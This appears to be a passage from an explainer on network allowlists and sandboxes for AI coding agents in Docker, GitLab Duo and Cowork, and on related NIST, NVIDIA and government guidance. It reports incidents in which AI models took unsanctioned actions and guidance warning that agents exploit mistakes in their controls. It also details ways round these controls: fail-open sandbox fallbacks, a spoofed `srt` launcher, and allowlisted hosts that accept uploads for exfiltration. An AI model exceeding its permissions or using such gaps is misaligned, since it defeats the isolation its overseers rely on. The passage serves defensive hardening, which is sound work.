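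Frequent traffic to a host doesn't prove that a task needs it. Before allowing the host, someone should find out which task used it and whether strangers can receive data there. NIST, the US standards agency, has a suitable rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, reproduced on the *SC-7(4)* page of SPARTA, a space-security reference. Organisations must document why each exception is needed and for how long, review exceptions regularly, and remove those no longer justified.

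A small error in an allowlist entry can break an installation. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself. Docker's own example for package managers permits `*.pypi.org` but not `pypi.org`, where Python's installer looks up packages by default. If a user copied that example on a closed network, Python packages would probably fail to install.

It is best to try enforcement on one team first, because the first days will produce the most refusals. A refusal may be due to a missing entry, a mistake by the agent or an attack, and it is often impossible to tell which from the host name alone, so someone has to check what led the agent there. If the request was legitimate, Docker lets the team permit the host for a single sandbox, so one unusual project doesn't lengthen everyone's list. Entries also need expiry dates, for the reason ForcedLeak showed.

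### Group and project rules in GitLab Duo

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agent tasks, called flows, as jobs on runners, the machines that also build and test a project's code. A November 2025 proposal in GitLab's issue tracker listed full network access as the default for runner jobs. Flows now normally run in a sandbox based on Anthropic's `sandbox-runtime` library. Unless someone permits more, a sandboxed flow can reach only the local machine, the customer's GitLab site and the service that coordinates flows, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*.

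The owner of a top-level group, which may contain many projects, sets a baseline. Each project can add its own rules in a file called `agent-config.yml`. One checkbox in the group's settings determines how the two combine:

| Rule in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| More permitted domains | Added to the group's list | Ignored |
| More blocked domains | Added to the group's list | Added to the group's list |
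| GitLab's recommended domains | The project's choice overrides the group's | The project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets | The project's choice overrides the group's | The project can only turn it off |

GitLab describes its sandbox rules as "simple to state and easy to get wrong". Suppose the group permits `packages.example` and a project adds `docs.example`. The project's flows can reach both sites in flexible mode but only the first in strict mode. In strict mode the `docs.example` entry stays in the file but has no effect, which could confuse whoever added it.

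Flexible mode lets a project open every Unix socket as well as allow domain names, even if the group had turned the sockets off. Access to a socket such as Docker's can amount to control of the whole machine. Because one checkbox covers all these settings, a group owner can't let projects add a documentation site without also letting them open the sockets.

An agent can't loosen its own rules just by editing its copy of the file, because GitLab reads only the version on the project's default branch. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* names branch protection and approval of proposed changes as the safeguards for that version. These safeguards also matter because the file can contain a setup script, which runs before the sandbox starts and, GitLab warns, can read the access token of whoever started the flow. Anyone who can change the file can therefore run code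 with other people's tokens, and GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for every change.

### When the sandbox cannot start

The sandbox works only if the job's software image includes Anthropic's library and the job can create namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the system. If either is missing, GitLab fails open by default, running the flow without the sandbox and putting a warning in the job log. The network rules, which block unlisted destinations by default, then don't apply, and the flow can reach anything the runner can.

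GitLab's rules for agent tools have the opposite combination. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, but a tool with no rule is always allowed.

GitLab explains that the sandbox fallback keeps flows running. But someone whose flow finishes normally has little reason to read the log, and an image without the library triggers the fallback on every run. If five projects out of a hundred use such images, a report that 95% of projects are protected would be accurate, but those five would never be protected.

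GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes the job fail instead of running without the sandbox. A group owner or administrator can turn it on, and a project's own files can't turn it off. This is probably the most important setting in the system, since every other network rule depends on the sandbox.

It still doesn't guarantee isolation. GitLab checks only whether the job has a command called `srt`, the name of the library's launcher. A project that supplies its own image or setup script can give that name to a different program. GitLab also suggests restricting traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or an equivalent rule in Kubernetes. A firewall on the host also covers the setup script.

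For most flows, failing is better. A stopped flow delays a code change until a person does the work or fixes the image, but nobody can get back source code or tokens that have left the company. A flow that repairs a live service might justify an exception, preferably with a firewall around it. Before turning the setting on, a group owner should search old job logs for the warning, because every affected project will stop working that day.

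The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, and that they keep some of their functions when others fail. GitLab's fallback instead keeps all the functions running without the protection.

Cowork shows a better way to combine the two recommendations. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault, but it presumably can't run the code it writes.

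### Ready-made lists and the closed setting

A team can start with a supplier's list instead of observing traffic. Docker offers a Balanced policy, which permits common development sites, and a Locked Down policy, which blocks everything, including the model provider's API. Under Locked Down, an agent that uses a hosted model can't start work until the user permits that API's address.

Docker describes the Balanced list by category. GitLab publishes all 171 entries of its optional recommended list, which covers similar ground and supplies most of the examples here:

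| Category | Example | What it allows the agent to do | What else it may allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers | `api.anthropic.com` | Call its model | Uploads to a stranger's account |
| Package managers | `registry.npmjs.org` | Install software libraries | Publishing data as a package |
| Code hosts | `github.com` | Copy repositories and read issues | Uploads to a stranger's repository |
| Container registries | `ghcr.io` | Download images for builds and tests | Uploading an image that contains data |
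| Cloud services | `*.s3.amazonaws.com` | Fetch build files and deploy software | Uploads to storage that anyone can rent |

If each entry has a 2% chance of being exploitable, the earlier formula gives a 97% chance that at least one of the 171 entries provides a way out. Several entries plainly accept uploads from any account holder, so the risk is clear even without the estimate. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that attackers could use the listed domains to exfiltrate data.

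A ready-made allowlist avoids days of minor blocked requests, which may justify its broader access for work on public code with no credentials within the agent's reach. For a repository that holds customer data, the closed setting is safer because it allows only entries that someone in the organisation chose to add. GitLab's list serves more than a dozen programming languages, though many projects use only one or two.

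Even a closed setting needs checking. On Docker's newer agent platform, a user chooses a package called a kit when creating a sandbox. *Network policies*, a page in the platform's documentation, says that a kit can bring network rules that the user can't edit. Docker's documentation is also inconsistent about connections other than web traffic. *Policies* explains how to permit some of them, while *Default security posture* lists them among the things no policy can change. A team that depends on the answer should test it by attempting such a connection.

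### Telling an agent why it was refused

To a program, a blocked download can look like a broken network. The agent may then retry it or look for a mirror site, and each attempt takes time and adds another refusal to the log. A useful message names the destination, identifies the refusal as a policy decision and explains how to request access:

> docs.example is not on this project's list of permitted sites. Retrying will not help. Continue without it, or ask the user to request access from the platform team.

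The message shouldn't list the permitted sites, since a hijacked agent could search the list for a site that accepts uploads. It also shouldn't suggest running the command outside the sandbox. Many programs display only an error code when a proxy refuses their requests, so the agent's harness may have to add the explanation.

Explanations helped FORGE's agents complete more tasks in the airline test. That test covered refused tool calls, and refused network connections may be harder to work around.

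### What it costs to run

| Cost | Evidence | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Broken installations | A missing domain stops a download; setup scripts can't install system packages in GitLab's hardened image | None found |
| Upkeep of lists | GitLab allows up to 500 entries in each list | None found for staff time |
| Refusal messages | Someone has to write them and connect them to the agent | None found for the cost |
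| Monitoring | Security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine | None found |
| Start-up failures | Cowork became unusable; GitLab flows stop or run unprotected | None found |
| Delay | Anthropic lists a full boot as the overhead of a virtual machine and calls its built-in sandbox "low-latency" | None found for start-up; 1.5 milliseconds for Uppala's tool proxy to filter a typical list |

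If upkeep meant checking every entry once a quarter, GitLab's 171 recommended entries would require 684 checks a year, or about 13 a week. A list of 500 would require about 38 a week, which would take more than six hours, assuming ten minutes per check.

Isolating Cowork in a virtual machine makes it harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect the virtual machine as a single program but cannot inspect what is inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that has to show auditors what runs on its computers may find this harder to accept than a slower start.

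Isolation also conflicted with some of Cowork's tools. Anthropic had been running local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, where updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some servers needed to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic moved the servers outside the virtual machine, so a company now has to decide which servers to trust, as it would with any other program.

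Suppliers publish security designs and occasionally report a reduction in approval prompts, but they don't publish how many tasks fail per week or how long people spend repairing the allowlist. A company deciding whether to adopt default deny would want to know both. OpenAI's logs probably contain much of this information for its own staff.

### What NVIDIA and NIST ask for

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI red team (specialists who attack its systems to find weaknesses), names three mandatory controls:

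- Block network access except to known-good locations.
- Block writing to files outside the agent's workspace.
- Block every change to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

For other actions, NVIDIA recommends a central denylist of sensitive files that no user can override, free access within the workspace, and an allowlist of specific exceptions. A person must approve anything else case by case.

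OpenAI's configuration is close to this, except that it lets users approve a type of action for a whole session. NVIDIA recommends a new approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers a single approval that covers later runs inadequate. Its advice is stricter, but would produce more of the prompts that users tend to approve without reading.

Docker's defaults don't meet the third mandatory control. An agent in a Docker sandbox can change configuration files and Git hooks in the workspace, and Docker refers users to guidance on what to review afterwards. A hostile hook could run on the user's own machine before that review.

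NIST's *SP 800-53* predates today's agents, but two of its controls require default deny. The network control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, requires organisations to deny inbound and outbound traffic by default and permit only connections that are "essential and approved". If an employee approves an unfamiliar domain when prompted, the connection is at most approved, since nobody has established that it is essential.

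Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception* describes a software control of the same form, in which an organisation identifies the programs allowed to run and blocks all others. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, requires organisations to review that list at least quarterly. This control works poorly for coding agents because a list that permits Python also permits any Python script an agent writes.

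NIST plans versions of its controls for systems with one agent and with several. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft of either. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.)

### Newer government guidance on agents

Other government advice already applies default deny to agents. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommended that organisations restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are still secure. They also advise applying the rule to the agents themselves, by denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry.

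In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre recommends denying connections by default "where possible" and using allowlists or service-aware proxies for the connections an agent needs. Such a proxy could enforce a rule like the one Anthropic added to Cowork, which permits only the user's own account. The centre is still preparing formal guidance.

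The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October with ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include strict network allowlists that send all traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices are voluntary.

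National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but the Australian-led guidance came out earlier, in May. The October practices are narrower. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions without instructions, and they count an attacker's injected text as an instruction. The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify, but the leaks from Cowork and Copilot would not.
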